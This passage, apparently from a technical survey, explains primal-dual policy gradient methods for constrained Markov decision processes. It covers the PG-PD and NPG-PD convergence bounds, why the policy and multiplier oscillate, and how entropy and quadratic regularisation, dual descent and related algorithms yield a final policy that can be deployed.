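Here the parameters $\theta$ are the action probabilities. A gradient step can produce numbers that are negative or don't sum to one, so $\mathcal P_\Theta$ moves them to the nearest valid probabilities. $\mathcal P_\Lambda$ keeps the multiplier in the interval $[0,\,2/((1-\gamma)\xi)]$. The multiplier rises when utility is below the threshold and falls when utility is above it.

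In the example with fast and careful actions, a PG-PD step changes the probability $p$ of playing fast by $\eta_1(1-\lambda)/2$, unless $p$ reaches 0 or 1. If $p=0.5$ and $\lambda=0$ at the start and both step sizes are 0.5, the first step moves $p$ to 0.75. The multiplier stays at 0 because the starting utility of 0.5 exceeds the required 0.4. The second step moves $p$ to 1, where the policy violates the constraint as much as possible, but raises the multiplier only to 0.075.

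For this method, Ding and colleagues prove that the averaged optimality gap and the averaged violation are both at most a constant times

$$\frac{|A|\,|S|}{(1-\gamma)^6\,T^{1/4}}\left\|\frac{d^{\pi^\star}}{\rho}\right\|_\infty^2 .$$

The last factor is the square of the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often training starts there. This requires every state to have a positive starting probability. With a uniform start over 1,000 states, the ratio can reach 1,000, which multiplies the bound by up to a million, in addition to the factor of 1,000 from $|S|$.

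The theorem also requires an initial policy whose reward is at least $V_r^\star$, the best reward achievable under the constraint. Training without the constraint will find one, but that policy either violates the constraint or already solves the problem, so in practice training has to begin with a violation. The requirement comes from the proof by induction, which needs the first policy's Lagrangian value to be at least $V_r^\star$ at $\lambda=0$. Ding and colleagues leave a less restrictive result to future work.

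The bound is too loose to be useful as a guarantee. With two states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, a ratio of 1 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound falls to 0.5 only after about $4\times10^{27}$ updates. This figure is not a forecast of how PG-PD behaves on such a problem.

### The natural update

*Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced NPG-PD, which replaces the plain policy gradient step with a natural policy gradient step and keeps the multiplier step. Ding and colleagues published the extended journal version in 2025.

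With a softmax policy, which has one score $\theta_{s,a}$ for each state-action pair, nobody has to build or invert the Fisher matrix. One round goes as follows:

1. Compute the advantages $A_r^{(t)}(s,a)$ and $A_g^{(t)}(s,a)$ of the current policy, and its utility value $V_g^{(t)}(\rho)$.
2. Combine the advantages at the current price: $A_L^{(t)}=A_r^{(t)}+\lambda^{(t)}A_g^{(t)}$.
3. Multiply each action's probability by $\exp\big(\eta_1A_L^{(t)}(s,a)/(1-\gamma)\big)$ and rescale so that the probabilities in each state add up to one.
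4. Move the multiplier by $-\eta_2\big(V_g^{(t)}(\rho)-b\big)$ and project it onto its interval.

Step 4 uses the utility of the policy from before step 3, so each update uses the other variable's old value. This delay matters later, when the policy and the multiplier start to oscillate.

Step 3 follows from reading the natural gradient as the solution of a regression problem. Up to the factor $1-\gamma$, the natural gradient is a vector $w$ that minimises

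$$\mathbb E_{s\sim d,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(A_L(s,a)-w^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big)^2\Big].$$

In other words, it is the best linear fit to the combined advantage when the inputs are the derivatives of the log-probabilities. For a softmax policy, raising the score of action $a'$ in state $s$ changes $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ at the rate $1-\pi(a'\mid s)$ if $a=a'$ and $-\pi(a'\mid s)$ otherwise. Scores in other states have no effect. The fitted value is therefore

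$$w^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=w_{s,a}-\sum_{a'}\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\,w_{s,a'}.$$

If $w=A_L$, the sum is the policy's average advantage in state $s$, which is zero because advantages measure deviations from the policy's average action value in that state. This leaves $A_L(s,a)$, so the fit is exact. Any other exact solution differs from $A_L$ by a constant in each state, which doesn't change the softmax. The natural step therefore adds $\eta_1A_L(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$ to each score. Taking exponentials turns the addition into multiplication, which gives step 3.

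The state frequencies $d(s)$ drop out of the update because an exact fit stays exact however we weight the states. A plain gradient on the same softmax scores would contain the factor $d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$, so the scores would hardly change for states the policy rarely visits or actions it rarely takes.

The same multiplicative rule is well known in online learning, where a learner uses it to reweight a set of options after each round of gains and losses. Those gains and losses come from outside the learner, whereas in NPG-PD they depend on the learner's own policy, so each policy update changes the advantages for the next round.

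The rule can change a policy very quickly. The journal theorem sets $\eta_1=2\log|A|$, which doesn't shrink as training gets longer. With two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, suppose one action's combined advantage exceeds the other's by 0.5, on a scale where values run up to 10. A single update then multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. But the multiplier step is $\eta_2=2(1-\gamma)/\sqrt T$. In a run of 1.96 million updates at the same discount, the multiplier changes by at most about 0.0014 per update, so it takes at least 700 updates to climb from 0 to 1.

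### What the two theorems promise

For NPG-PD with a softmax policy and these step sizes, Ding and colleagues prove

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(V_r^\star-V_r^{(t)}\big)\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},\qquad
\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(b-V_g^{(t)}\big)\Big]_+\le\frac{2/\xi+4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}.$$

| | PG-PD | NPG-PD |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Action probabilities | Softmax scores |
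| Averaged error after $T$ updates | order $T^{-1/4}$ | order $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Extra updates for a tenfold smaller error | 10,000 times as many | 100 times as many |
| Dependence on numbers of states and actions | $\lvert S\rvert\,\lvert A\rvert$, plus the visit ratio | none |
| Horizon factor | $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$ |
| Starting distribution | positive in every state | any |
| Starting policy | reward at least $V_r^\star$ | any |

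(The stated constants for NPG-PD are for a start at $\lambda=0$ with all actions equally likely. Ding and colleagues note that convergence holds from any start.)

Although the number of updates does not depend on the number of states, each exact update takes longer when there are more states because it requires computing the values of the current policy in every state.

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, so that values lie between 0 and 10, with a Slater constant of $\xi=1$ and a tolerance of 0.5. The gap bound is then $700/\sqrt T$, which reaches 0.5 after 1.96 million updates. The violation bound is $600/\sqrt T$, which reaches 0.5 after 1.44 million. Until about update 4,900, the gap bound is uninformative because it exceeds 10, the largest possible gap. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 while keeping the tolerance at 5% of the value range multiplies the number of updates needed for the gap bound by a hundred,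 to 196 million.

A problem with less slack needs more updates to control the violation. If $\xi=0.1$, the factor $2/\xi+4\xi$ rises from 6 to 20.4, and the violation bound requires 16.6 million updates. The gap bound doesn't depend on $\xi$, so it still requires 1.96 million. For small $\xi$, the number of updates required by the violation bound grows as $1/\xi^2$, reaching about 1.6 billion at $\xi=0.01$.

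Oddly, the term $4\xi$ makes the bound worse when the margin is large. At $\xi=10$ the factor is 40.2. The user can avoid this because a policy with a margin of 10 also has a margin of 1, and the algorithm's interval can be set with the smaller number. A value of about 0.7 minimizes the factor.

The 2020 paper uses half the multiplier step and gives smaller constants for the same rates, 4 for the gap and $1/\xi+4\xi$ for the violation. These constants would reduce the two counts above to 640,000 and one million. With the 2020 step size, the journal version's proof also gives 4 for the gap, but it gives $2/\xi$ where the 2020 theorem has $1/\xi$, so the later violation bound is safer to quote.

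Soon after the first paper, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved a faster rate, of order $\log(T)/T$ for both errors, in *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence*. They used natural gradient steps on a modified value function and modified multipliers. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 650 iterations at this rate instead of 10,000. Ding and colleagues object that schemes of this kind update the policy in an inner loop each time the multiplier changes, which often takes more computation and makes the parameters harder to tune.

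### How the proof works

The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, an identity that holds for reward and utility alike:

$$V^{\pi}(\rho)-V^{\pi'}(\rho)=\frac1{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi'}(s,a)\big].$$

The difference in value between two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ can be computed by following $\pi$ and adding up the advantages that its actions have under $\pi'$. When $\pi$ is the best constrained policy $\pi^\star$ and $\pi'$ is $\pi^{(t)}$, these are the same advantages that NPG-PD uses in its update.

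The next step measures how far the current policy is from $\pi^\star$ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi^{(t)})=\sum_a\pi^\star(a\mid s)\log\big(\pi^\star(a\mid s)/\pi^{(t)}(a\mid s)\big)$, averaged over the states that $\pi^\star$ visits. Write $Z^{(t)}(s)$ for the sum by which step 3 of the algorithm rescales the probabilities. Inserting the multiplicative update into the lemma gives

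$$\big(V_r^\star-V_r^{(t)}\big)+\lambda^{(t)}\big(V_g^\star-V_g^{(t)}\big)=\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{t+1}}{\eta_1}+\frac{\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\star}\log Z^{(t)}(s)}{\eta_1}.$$

When the KL terms are summed over all updates, they cancel in pairs and leave at most the initial distance. If the initial policy gives every action equal probability, that distance is at most $\log|A|$. Because the distance is an average over states, it doesn't grow with their number. Choosing $\eta_1=2\log|A|$ cancels the dependence on the number of actions, so neither number appears in the theorem.

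The $\log Z^{(t)}$ terms are never negative. Each policy update raises $V_r+\lambda^{(t)}V_g$, the Lagrangian value at the current multiplier, by at least $(1-\gamma)/\eta_1$ times the average of $\log Z^{(t)}$, although reward or utility alone may fall. If the multiplier were fixed, these improvements would also telescope, and their total could not exceed the range of possible Lagrangian values. Because the multiplier changes, the sum picks up an error proportional to $\eta_2$.

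We still need to bound the multiplier term on the left. Expanding the square of the multiplier update shows that the average of $-\lambda^{(t)}(V_g^\star-V_g^{(t)})$ is at most $\eta_2/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$. This requires only that $\pi^\star$ meet the constraint. The gap bound follows, with an error of order $1/T+\eta_2$, without using the Slater constant.

To bound the violation, the proof compares the multipliers that the algorithm chose with one fixed multiplier, the upper end of the interval, $C=2/((1-\gamma)\xi)$. Standard gradient descent arguments bound the difference by terms of order $C^2/(\eta_2T)$ and $\eta_2$, where $\eta_2$ is the multiplier's step size. This gives a bound $\delta$ on the sum of the averaged gap and $C$ times the averaged violation. Since occupancy measures can be averaged, a single policy $\pi'$ has exactly these averaged values, so the Slater bound applies to it.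 Because $C$ is at least twice the best multiplier, the violation is at most $2\delta/C$. Increasing $\eta_2$ shrinks the first error term but enlarges the second, and the two balance when $\eta_2$ is of order $1/\sqrt T$. This choice gives the rate, but it requires the user to fix the length of the run in advance.

*Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) extends the argument to any primal-dual algorithm. It splits the averaged gap and violation into a primal regret and a dual regret. The primal regret measures how much worse the policies did than the best policy under the multipliers they faced, and the dual regret does the same for the multipliers. Any pair of update rules with low regret therefore keeps the averaged gap and violation small, provided that the multiplier's interval extends beyond $\lambda^\star$.

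The proof also assumes exact advantages, which make the identity above an equality. It assumes the softmax class, which makes the regression exact and includes policies arbitrarily close to $\pi^\star$; a smaller class adds an approximation error. Rewards and utilities lie between 0 and 1, so any two values differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The proof does not require the KL divergence to shrink from one update to the next.

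### Why the policies circle

In the example with fast and careful actions, the difference between the two combined advantages is $1-\lambda$. Let $\theta=\log(p/(1-p))$ be the log-odds of playing fast. With the same step size $\eta$ for both updates, and away from the ends of the interval, NPG-PD is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta(1-\lambda),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda-\eta(0.6-p).$$

The only resting point is $p=0.6$, $\lambda=1$, the solution of the problem. Suppose training is close to it, with log-odds off by a small amount $u$ and the multiplier off by $v$. At $p=0.6$, a small change in log-odds changes $p$ by $p(1-p)=0.24$ times as much, so

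$$\begin{pmatrix}u\\ v\end{pmatrix}\leftarrow\begin{pmatrix}1&-\eta\\ 0.24\,\eta&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\ v\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are $1\pm i\,\eta\sqrt{0.24}$. The errors rotate because the eigenvalues are complex, and they grow because the eigenvalues' absolute value, $\sqrt{1+0.24\,\eta^2}$, is greater than 1. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance from the solution (measured as $\sqrt{0.24u^2+v^2}$) grows by about 0.12% a step, and one full turn takes about 128 steps. After each turn, the policy is about 17% further from the solution than it was one turn earlier.

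Smaller steps only slow this down. Halving $\eta$ doubles the number of steps per turn and reduces the growth per turn to about 8%. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the run keeps circling without growth. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi)+\tfrac12(\lambda-1)^2$ stays constant, so a run that starts away from the solution never gets closer. Plain PG-PD has the same problem, and its linearised errors grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2/2}$ per step.

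The averages still converge. Each update changes the multiplier by $\eta$ times the current shortfall in utility. Over a full turn, the multiplier returns to its starting value, so the changes sum to zero, and so do the shortfalls. The average of $p$ over the turn is therefore exactly 0.6. More generally, if the multiplier starts at 0 and never hits its upper limit, the average shortfall after $T$ updates is at most $\lambda^{(T)}/(\eta_2T)$, however much the policy oscillates.

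The step sizes in the theorem produce very wide swings. For a run of 1,000 updates they are $\eta_1=1.386$ and $\eta_2=0.063$. Starting from equal probabilities and a multiplier of 0, the first turn looks like this:

| Update | Multiplier | Probability of fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.999 |
| 41 | 0.99 | above 0.999999 |
| 83 | 2.05 | 0.64 |
| 84 | 2.05 | 0.29 |
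| 112 | 1.01 | below 0.000001 |
| 142 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 143 | 0 | 0.70 |

The multiplier takes about 40 updates to reach its correct value of 1. By then the log-odds have risen to about 30, and the multiplier has to stay above 1 for just as long to bring them back down. So the policy switches to the careful action only when the multiplier reaches 2, and the same overshoot then happens in the other direction. The pattern repeats from update 143.

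Of the first 143 policies, 83 violate the constraint, and all but nine play one of the two actions more than 95% of the time. Across all 143, the average reward is 0.585 and the average utility is 0.415. The averaged gap is therefore 0.015, well within the 0.22 that the theorem allows after 1,000 updates, and the averaged violation is zero. These results are consistent with the theorem, but anyone who deploys the last policy gets whichever extreme the run stopped at.

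Starting closer to the solution would not help for long. At these step sizes, small errors grow by about 1% per update, or a factor of about 33,000 over the run, until they become too large for the linear approximation to hold.

Lu and colleagues observed this oscillation with the same two actions and these step sizes, over 1,000 updates with a required utility of 0.7. Oscillation also occurs outside toy examples. Ding and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk under a speed limit, and report that early oscillation slowed NPG-PD on the one-legged Hopper task, although NPG-PD still finished with higher rewards than two competing methods, CUP and FOCOPS. They leave the oscillation to future work.

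In training logs, the circling appears as a regular rise and fall in both the multiplier and the current policy's utility. The multiplier peaks as utility climbs back through the threshold, which in the linear regime is a quarter of a cycle after utility's lowest point. Sampling noise does not produce this fixed delay. Running averages hide the cycle, so it helps to plot the current values too. When the constraint has slack at the reward-maximising policy, the multiplier can settle at zero and the cycle may not appear.

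### The cost of deploying a mixture

The theorem's guarantee does apply to the mixture of all $T$ training policies. The first drawback of using the mixture is storage. In the calculation with $\gamma=0.9$, it consists of 1.96 million policies. At four bytes per number, storing them takes about 78 gigabytes for a problem with 1,000 states and ten actions, and nearly 8 terabytes if each policy is a neural network with a million parameters.

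Storing only a random sample of the policies takes less memory but adds sampling error. The policies in the table above vary so much that the average utility of a sample of 100 has a standard error of more than 0.04, which is over 10% of the threshold of 0.4.

Anyone using a mixture must also keep to one policy for the whole run. For example, the robot with the two corridor policies always brakes if it draws one of them at the start. If it draws again after the turn, it follows the wrong policy half the time and brakes with probability 0.5. The equivalent single policy weights each stored policy by how often it visits the state:

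$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_t d^{(t)}(s)\,\pi^{(t)}(a\mid s)}{\sum_t d^{(t)}(s)}.$$

In a large problem, computing the visit frequencies $d^{(t)}(s)$ is infeasible.

Drawing a policy at random is itself a safety problem. In the run above, a random draw from the first turn has a 58% chance of giving a policy that violates the constraint, and most of those policies play fast almost every time. The system is also harder to test before release, because you can learn little about one stored policy by testing another, so a full test has to evaluate them all.

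Evaluating the stored policies and keeping the best one that meets the constraint sometimes works well, since a circling policy has to cross the threshold, but an update can jump over the good region. In the run above, $p$ goes from 0.64 to 0.29 in a single update, and the best feasible policy of the first turn is the untrained one at $p=0.5$. Small averaged errors don't guarantee that the sequence contains a good policy. The learner that alternates between $p=0.3$ and $p=0.9$ has perfect averages, but its only feasible policy earns half the optimal reward. Reliably obtaining one good policy requires changing the updates themselves. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, 2023), for example, damps the circling with penalty terms or optimistic gradient steps.

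## Regularising so that the final policy can be deployed

NPG-PD circles because nothing in its updates pulls the policy and the multiplier towards the solution. Regularised methods create that pull by adding two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_{\tau,\mu}(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi(\rho)+\lambda\big(V_g^\pi(\rho)-b\big)+\tau\,\mathcal H(\pi)+\frac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2.$$

Policy steps still increase this function, and multiplier steps still decrease it. The discounted entropy $\mathcal H(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[\sum_t\gamma^t(-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t))\big]$ is largest when the policy plays all actions equally often. The weights $\tau$ and $\mu$ are small and positive. With the entropy term, each multiplier has a single best policy. The quadratic term makes the best multiplier easier to find, but it also makes the solution violate the constraint.

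### Entropy on the policy

In the example with fast and careful actions, entropy breaks the tie at $\lambda=1$. The best probability of playing fast is now

$$p(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-\lambda)/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau=0.05$, multipliers of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give $p=0.88$, 0.5 and 0.12, and a multiplier of 0.980 gives the required 0.6. The same holds in any finite MDP, where the best policy for a given $\lambda$ plays each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q_\tau^\star(s,a)/\tau)$. The soft value $Q_\tau$ is the ordinary action value for the reward $r+\lambda g$, plus the entropy bonuses the policy will collect later.

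Uniqueness also makes the dual function $D_\tau(\lambda)=\max_\pi L_{\tau,0}(\pi,\lambda)$ differentiable. Its derivative is $V_g-b$, evaluated at the best policy for that $\lambda$. In the example without entropy, this derivative jumps from −0.4 to 0.6 as $\lambda$ passes 1. With entropy it changes continuously, at a rate of at most $1/(4\tau)$, which is 5 at $\tau=0.05$. For $m$ constraints, Lu and colleagues bound the rate by

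$$G_\tau=\frac{m}{\tau(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

A small $\tau$ therefore requires a very accurate multiplier. At $\tau=0.001$, an error of 0.0001 in the multiplier changes $p$ by about 0.024 near the solution.

A large $\tau$ reduces the reward by at most $\tau\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$. In the two-action example no reward is lost, because the constraint already fixes $p$. Suppose there is also a third action with reward 0.45 and utility 0.45. Playing it never helps, since an even mix of fast and careful earns 0.5 of each. At $\tau=0.05$ the regularised policy still plays it 6% of the time and earns 0.594 instead of 0.6. The bound on this loss is 0.055. With the same $\tau$, $\gamma=0.9$ and ten actions, the bound is 1.15, where returns can be as high as 10.

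### The entropy-regularised natural gradient

For a fixed multiplier, the natural gradient step with entropy is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)^{\,1-\eta\tau/(1-\gamma)}\ \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\,Q_\tau^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

This update differs from the multiplicative rule in NPG-PD only in using soft values and raising the old probability to a power below 1. That exponent shrinks the old differences between log-probabilities at each update, so the effect of earlier updates gradually fades, including that of the large scores that built up while the multiplier was wrong.

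*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates the main convergence theorem for this update, which Cen and colleagues proved. For a tabular softmax policy and any step size $\eta$ up to $(1-\gamma)/\tau$, the error shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per update. The theorem needs no assumptions about the constraints because the multiplier is fixed. Convergence is linear, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes the same number of updates. A later asymptotic analysis found a factor of $(1+\eta\tau)^{-2}$ once the policy is close to its limit, which is about twice as fast when $\eta\tau$ is small.

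At the largest permitted step, the factor is $\gamma$. A tenfold reduction then takes about 22 updates with $\gamma=0.9$ and about 230 with $\gamma=0.99$. At this step size, the exponent on the old probability is zero, so the new policy depends on the old one only through its soft values. In the two-action example, where $\gamma=0$, one such update gives the exact best policy.

Errors in the soft values do not build up over the run, but more updates cannot fully remove their effect. In the version of the theorem that Lu and colleagues use, an error of at most $\mathcal E$ in every soft value leaves the policy's soft values off by up to about $2\mathcal E/(1-\gamma)^2$ at the largest step size. At $\gamma=0.9$, that is $200\mathcal E$.

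### A quadratic term on the multiplier

Entropy smooths the dual function but leaves it almost straight wherever the best policy is nearly deterministic. In the example, the curvature at $\lambda=0.5$ with $\tau=0.05$ is only about 0.001. Adding $\tfrac\mu2\lambda^2$ raises the curvature by $\mu$ everywhere, which makes the function strongly convex. Gradient descent with a suitable step size then reduces the multiplier's distance to the minimiser by at least a fixed fraction at every step.

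The cost appears as soon as the derivative is set to zero. If the regularised multiplier is positive, the solution satisfies

$$b-V_g=\mu\lambda,$$

so the policy falls short of the threshold by exactly $\mu$ times the multiplier. The shortfall is largest on problems with little slack, because their multipliers can be large.

To see both terms at work, take the two-action run with $\eta=0.1$ for both variables. The updates are now

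$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta(1-\lambda-\tau\theta),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda-\eta(0.6-p+\mu\lambda).$$

Linearising around each resting point, as for NPG-PD, gives the following:

| $\tau$ | $\mu$ | Resting $p$ | Resting $\lambda$ | Shortfall | Change in distance per update | Change per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0 | +0.12% | +17% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.980 | 0 | −0.13% | −15% |
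| 0 | 0.05 | 0.650 | 1.000 | 0.050 | −0.14% | −16% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.648 | 0.969 | 0.048 | −0.39% | −40% |

Entropy regularisation alone leaves $p$ at 0.6 and turns the outward spiral inward, but only if $\tau$ exceeds $0.24\eta$, which is 0.024 at this step size. Adding dual regularisation improves stability and cuts the number of updates for a tenfold reduction from about 1,770 to about 600, but it biases the constraint, so the policy settles at a utility of 0.352 instead of 0.4. More training does not remove this bias, because 0.352 is the correct answer to the regularised problem.

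In this example, the quadratic term is not worth the shortfall it causes. Dropping it and doubling the entropy weight to 0.1 gives almost the same speed, with $p$ still at 0.6. Dual regularisation is more useful in larger problems, where more entropy lowers the reward, and in the proofs, which require curvature across the whole multiplier interval, not only near the solution. A user who keeps the term can lower $\mu$ along with the error tolerance, or raise the threshold slightly in advance to offset the shortfall.

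### Dual descent

The most direct way to use a smooth dual function is to minimise it. Dual descent runs the entropy-regularised update at a fixed multiplier until the policy is nearly optimal, measures that policy's utility, and then changes the multiplier. The policy and multiplier do not oscillate, because the policy adapts to each multiplier before the next change.

*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021) uses Nesterov's accelerated gradient method to update the multiplier. For the entropy-regularised problem, the optimality gap, the constraint violation and the distance to the optimal policy are all $O(1/T)$ after about $T$ iterations, so reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ takes $\tilde O(1/\epsilon)$ iterations. The unregularised problem takes $\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)$, because the regularisation weight $\tau$ must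 shrink with $\epsilon$. The analysis requires a Slater policy and a starting distribution that gives every state positive probability, which excludes, for example, a robot that always starts from its charging dock.

A problem with few constraints has few multipliers, so much faster searches are possible. With one multiplier, bisection is enough. If the best policy at the midpoint violates the constraint, the multiplier is too low, and the lower half of the interval can be discarded. In the two-action example, 12 halvings of $[0,3.33]$ locate the multiplier to within 0.001, which at $\tau=0.05$ determines $p$ to within 0.005.

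Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence*, extended the idea to several constraints with Vaidya's cutting-plane method. The method keeps a polytope that contains the best multipliers, evaluates the dual gradient at a central point, and cuts away a region that the gradient rules out. At the end, the policy optimiser runs once more at the best multiplier found, and its output is the policy to deploy. The number of policy gradient calls is of order

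$$\frac{m}{(1-\gamma)\,\zeta}$$

times two factors that are logarithmic in $1/\epsilon$.

The theory requires $\zeta$, a constant of the cutting-plane method, to be at most $10^{-7}$, although Gladin and colleagues report that values near 0.1 usually work in practice. They estimate that the method beats earlier methods with rates of order $1/\epsilon$ once $\epsilon$ falls below about $\zeta/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.9$, this threshold is $10^{-5}$ for the theoretical constant, while the practical one imposes no restriction. They also tested the method on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that must swing up to a given height, with two added constraints. The test used a neural policy, which the theorem does not cover. The method earned more total reward than AR-CPO, an accelerated dual method, at a similar speed.

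Nested loops are hard to tune. If the inner loop stops too early, the multiplier update relies on a policy that has not converged, and if it runs too long, most of the computation goes into refining policies that the next multiplier update makes obsolete.

### One loop with both penalties

RPG-PD, from Ding (2023), removes the inner loop by taking one regularised policy step and one regularised multiplier step at a time, with the same step size $\eta$ and $\mu=\tau$. The bottom row of the table above shows this method on the two-action example, but without RPG-PD's restriction that every action has probability at least $\epsilon_0/|A|$. The restriction is there because the proof relies on bounded gradients, and the entropy bonus $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. Mondal and Aggarwal discuss the same obstacle in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized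 Policies in Constrained MDPs* (2024), which extends regularised training to general policy classes.

The theorem tracks the squared distance of the multiplier from the regularised solution together with the KL divergence of the policy from it. Write $\Phi_t$ for this combined distance after $t$ updates. Up to constants and logarithms,

$$\Phi_{t+1}\ \lesssim\ e^{-\eta\tau t}\,\Phi_1+\frac{\eta}{\tau}.$$

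The product $\eta\tau$ determines the convergence speed, and the ratio $\eta/\tau$ determines the remaining error. To obtain a policy within $\epsilon$ of the original problem's optimum in both reward and constraint, the theorem uses $\tau$ of order $\epsilon^2$, $\eta$ of order $\epsilon^4$ and $\epsilon_0=\epsilon$. The product is then of order $\epsilon^6$, which gives a bound of order $\epsilon^{-6}\log^2(1/\epsilon)$ updates. Every policy from that point on is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in both respects, so the user can stop and deploy the current one.

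At $\epsilon=0.1$ the bound is about five million updates, ignoring constants. The corresponding settings, $\tau=0.01$ and $\eta=0.0001$, are also slow in the two-action example, where a tenfold reduction takes about 2.3 million updates. The policy then settles with a shortfall of 0.01, a tenth of the target. Tuning the parameters for a particular problem can work far better than using the theorem's general settings.

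### Tracking a moving target

Lu and colleagues start from dual descent and ask how little work the inner loop can do. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with the multiplier at 0.
2. Take $K$ entropy-regularised natural gradient steps at the current multiplier, starting from the previous policy.
3. Measure the new policy's utility and set $\lambda$ to $(1-\beta\mu)\lambda-\beta(V_g-b)$, projected onto its interval. Here $\beta$ is the multiplier's step size.
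4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds.
5. Hold the final multiplier fixed, run $J$ more policy steps from the initial policy, and return the result.

Step 5, the recovery loop, solves for a new policy using the last multiplier, and this policy is deployed instead of the last one from training. The loop takes little computation because linear convergence makes $J$ of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$. With this step, training only has to find an accurate multiplier.

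With $K=1$, the algorithm alternates single steps like RPG-PD, but the two variables move at very different speeds. The policy takes the largest permitted step, $\eta=(1-\gamma)/\tau$, while the multiplier moves slowly. In the two-action example with $\tau=\mu=\beta=0.05$, the multiplier climbs steadily from 0, and after about 70 rounds $p$ has come down to 0.65 without overshooting. (The example flatters the method, because at $\gamma=0$ one policy step solves the inner problem exactly.)

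The proof first removes the coverage assumption. Changing the multipliers by a total of $\delta$ changes the best soft values by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The best policy's action probabilities, again summed over actions, then change by at most $\delta/(\tau(1-\gamma))$. Both bounds hold in every state, so it doesn't matter where training starts. They directly give the smoothness constant $G_\tau$.

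Next comes the effect of using an imperfect policy. Let $\delta_t$ be the error in the dual gradient at round $t$. Then

$$\|\lambda_T-\lambda_{\tau,\mu}^\star\|\ \le\ e^{-\beta\mu T/2}\,\|\lambda_{\tau,\mu}^\star\|+\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(1-\frac{\beta\mu}{2}\Big)^{T-t-1}\delta_t,$$

where $\lambda_{\tau,\mu}^\star$ is the regularised solution. The quadratic penalty makes old errors fade, so a constant error $\delta$ contributes at most $2\delta/\mu$ in the end. Without the penalty, errors would accumulate.

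If the inner loop runs for order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, the errors are negligible, so only the first term matters. Smoothness limits $\beta$ to order $\tau$. With $\tau$ and $\mu$ of order $\epsilon$, the exponent $\beta\mu T$ becomes large when $T$ is of order $\epsilon^{-2}$, up to logarithms. This matches the rate of Ying and colleagues with plain gradient descent in place of acceleration.

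For $K=1$, the policy chases a target that moves whenever the multiplier does. Each policy step multiplies the tracking error by at most $(1+\gamma)/2$, and each multiplier step adds an amount of order $\beta$. (The main text of the paper gives the multiplier's movement as order $\beta\mu$, but the proof in the appendix derives order $\beta$.) The tracking error therefore levels off at order $\beta$. The rest is a chain of conversions:

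- the dual gradient is off by order $\beta/\tau$;
- the multiplier is off by order $\beta/(\tau\mu)$;
- the recovered policy's values are off by order $\beta/(\tau^2\mu)$.

With $\tau=\mu=\epsilon$, the last error is at most $\epsilon$ if $\beta=\epsilon^4$. The run needs about $1/(\beta\mu)$ rounds, which is $\epsilon^{-5}$.

A warm start improves this considerably. Let $\ell$ be the largest difference between the log-probabilities of the current policy and its target. For a fixed target, one step at the largest step size gives

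$$\ell_{\text{new}}\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\ell^2.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.05 shrinks to at most 0.023, then 0.005, then 0.0002. Starting from 0.2, the same bound gives 0.36, which is larger than the initial error. The run must therefore begin close to the target, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the initial error has to be below about 0.01. With $K$ steps, the tracking error levels off at order $(\beta/\tau)^{2^K}$. Repeating the conversions allows $\beta=\epsilon^{1+3/2^K}$ and gives $\epsilon^{-(2+3/2^K)}$ rounds.

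The next table counts policy gradient evaluations, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Policy steps per multiplier step | With dual regularisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
| 1, any initial policy | $\epsilon^{-5}$ | $\epsilon^{-7}$ |
| 1, warm start | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | $\epsilon^{-5.5}$ |
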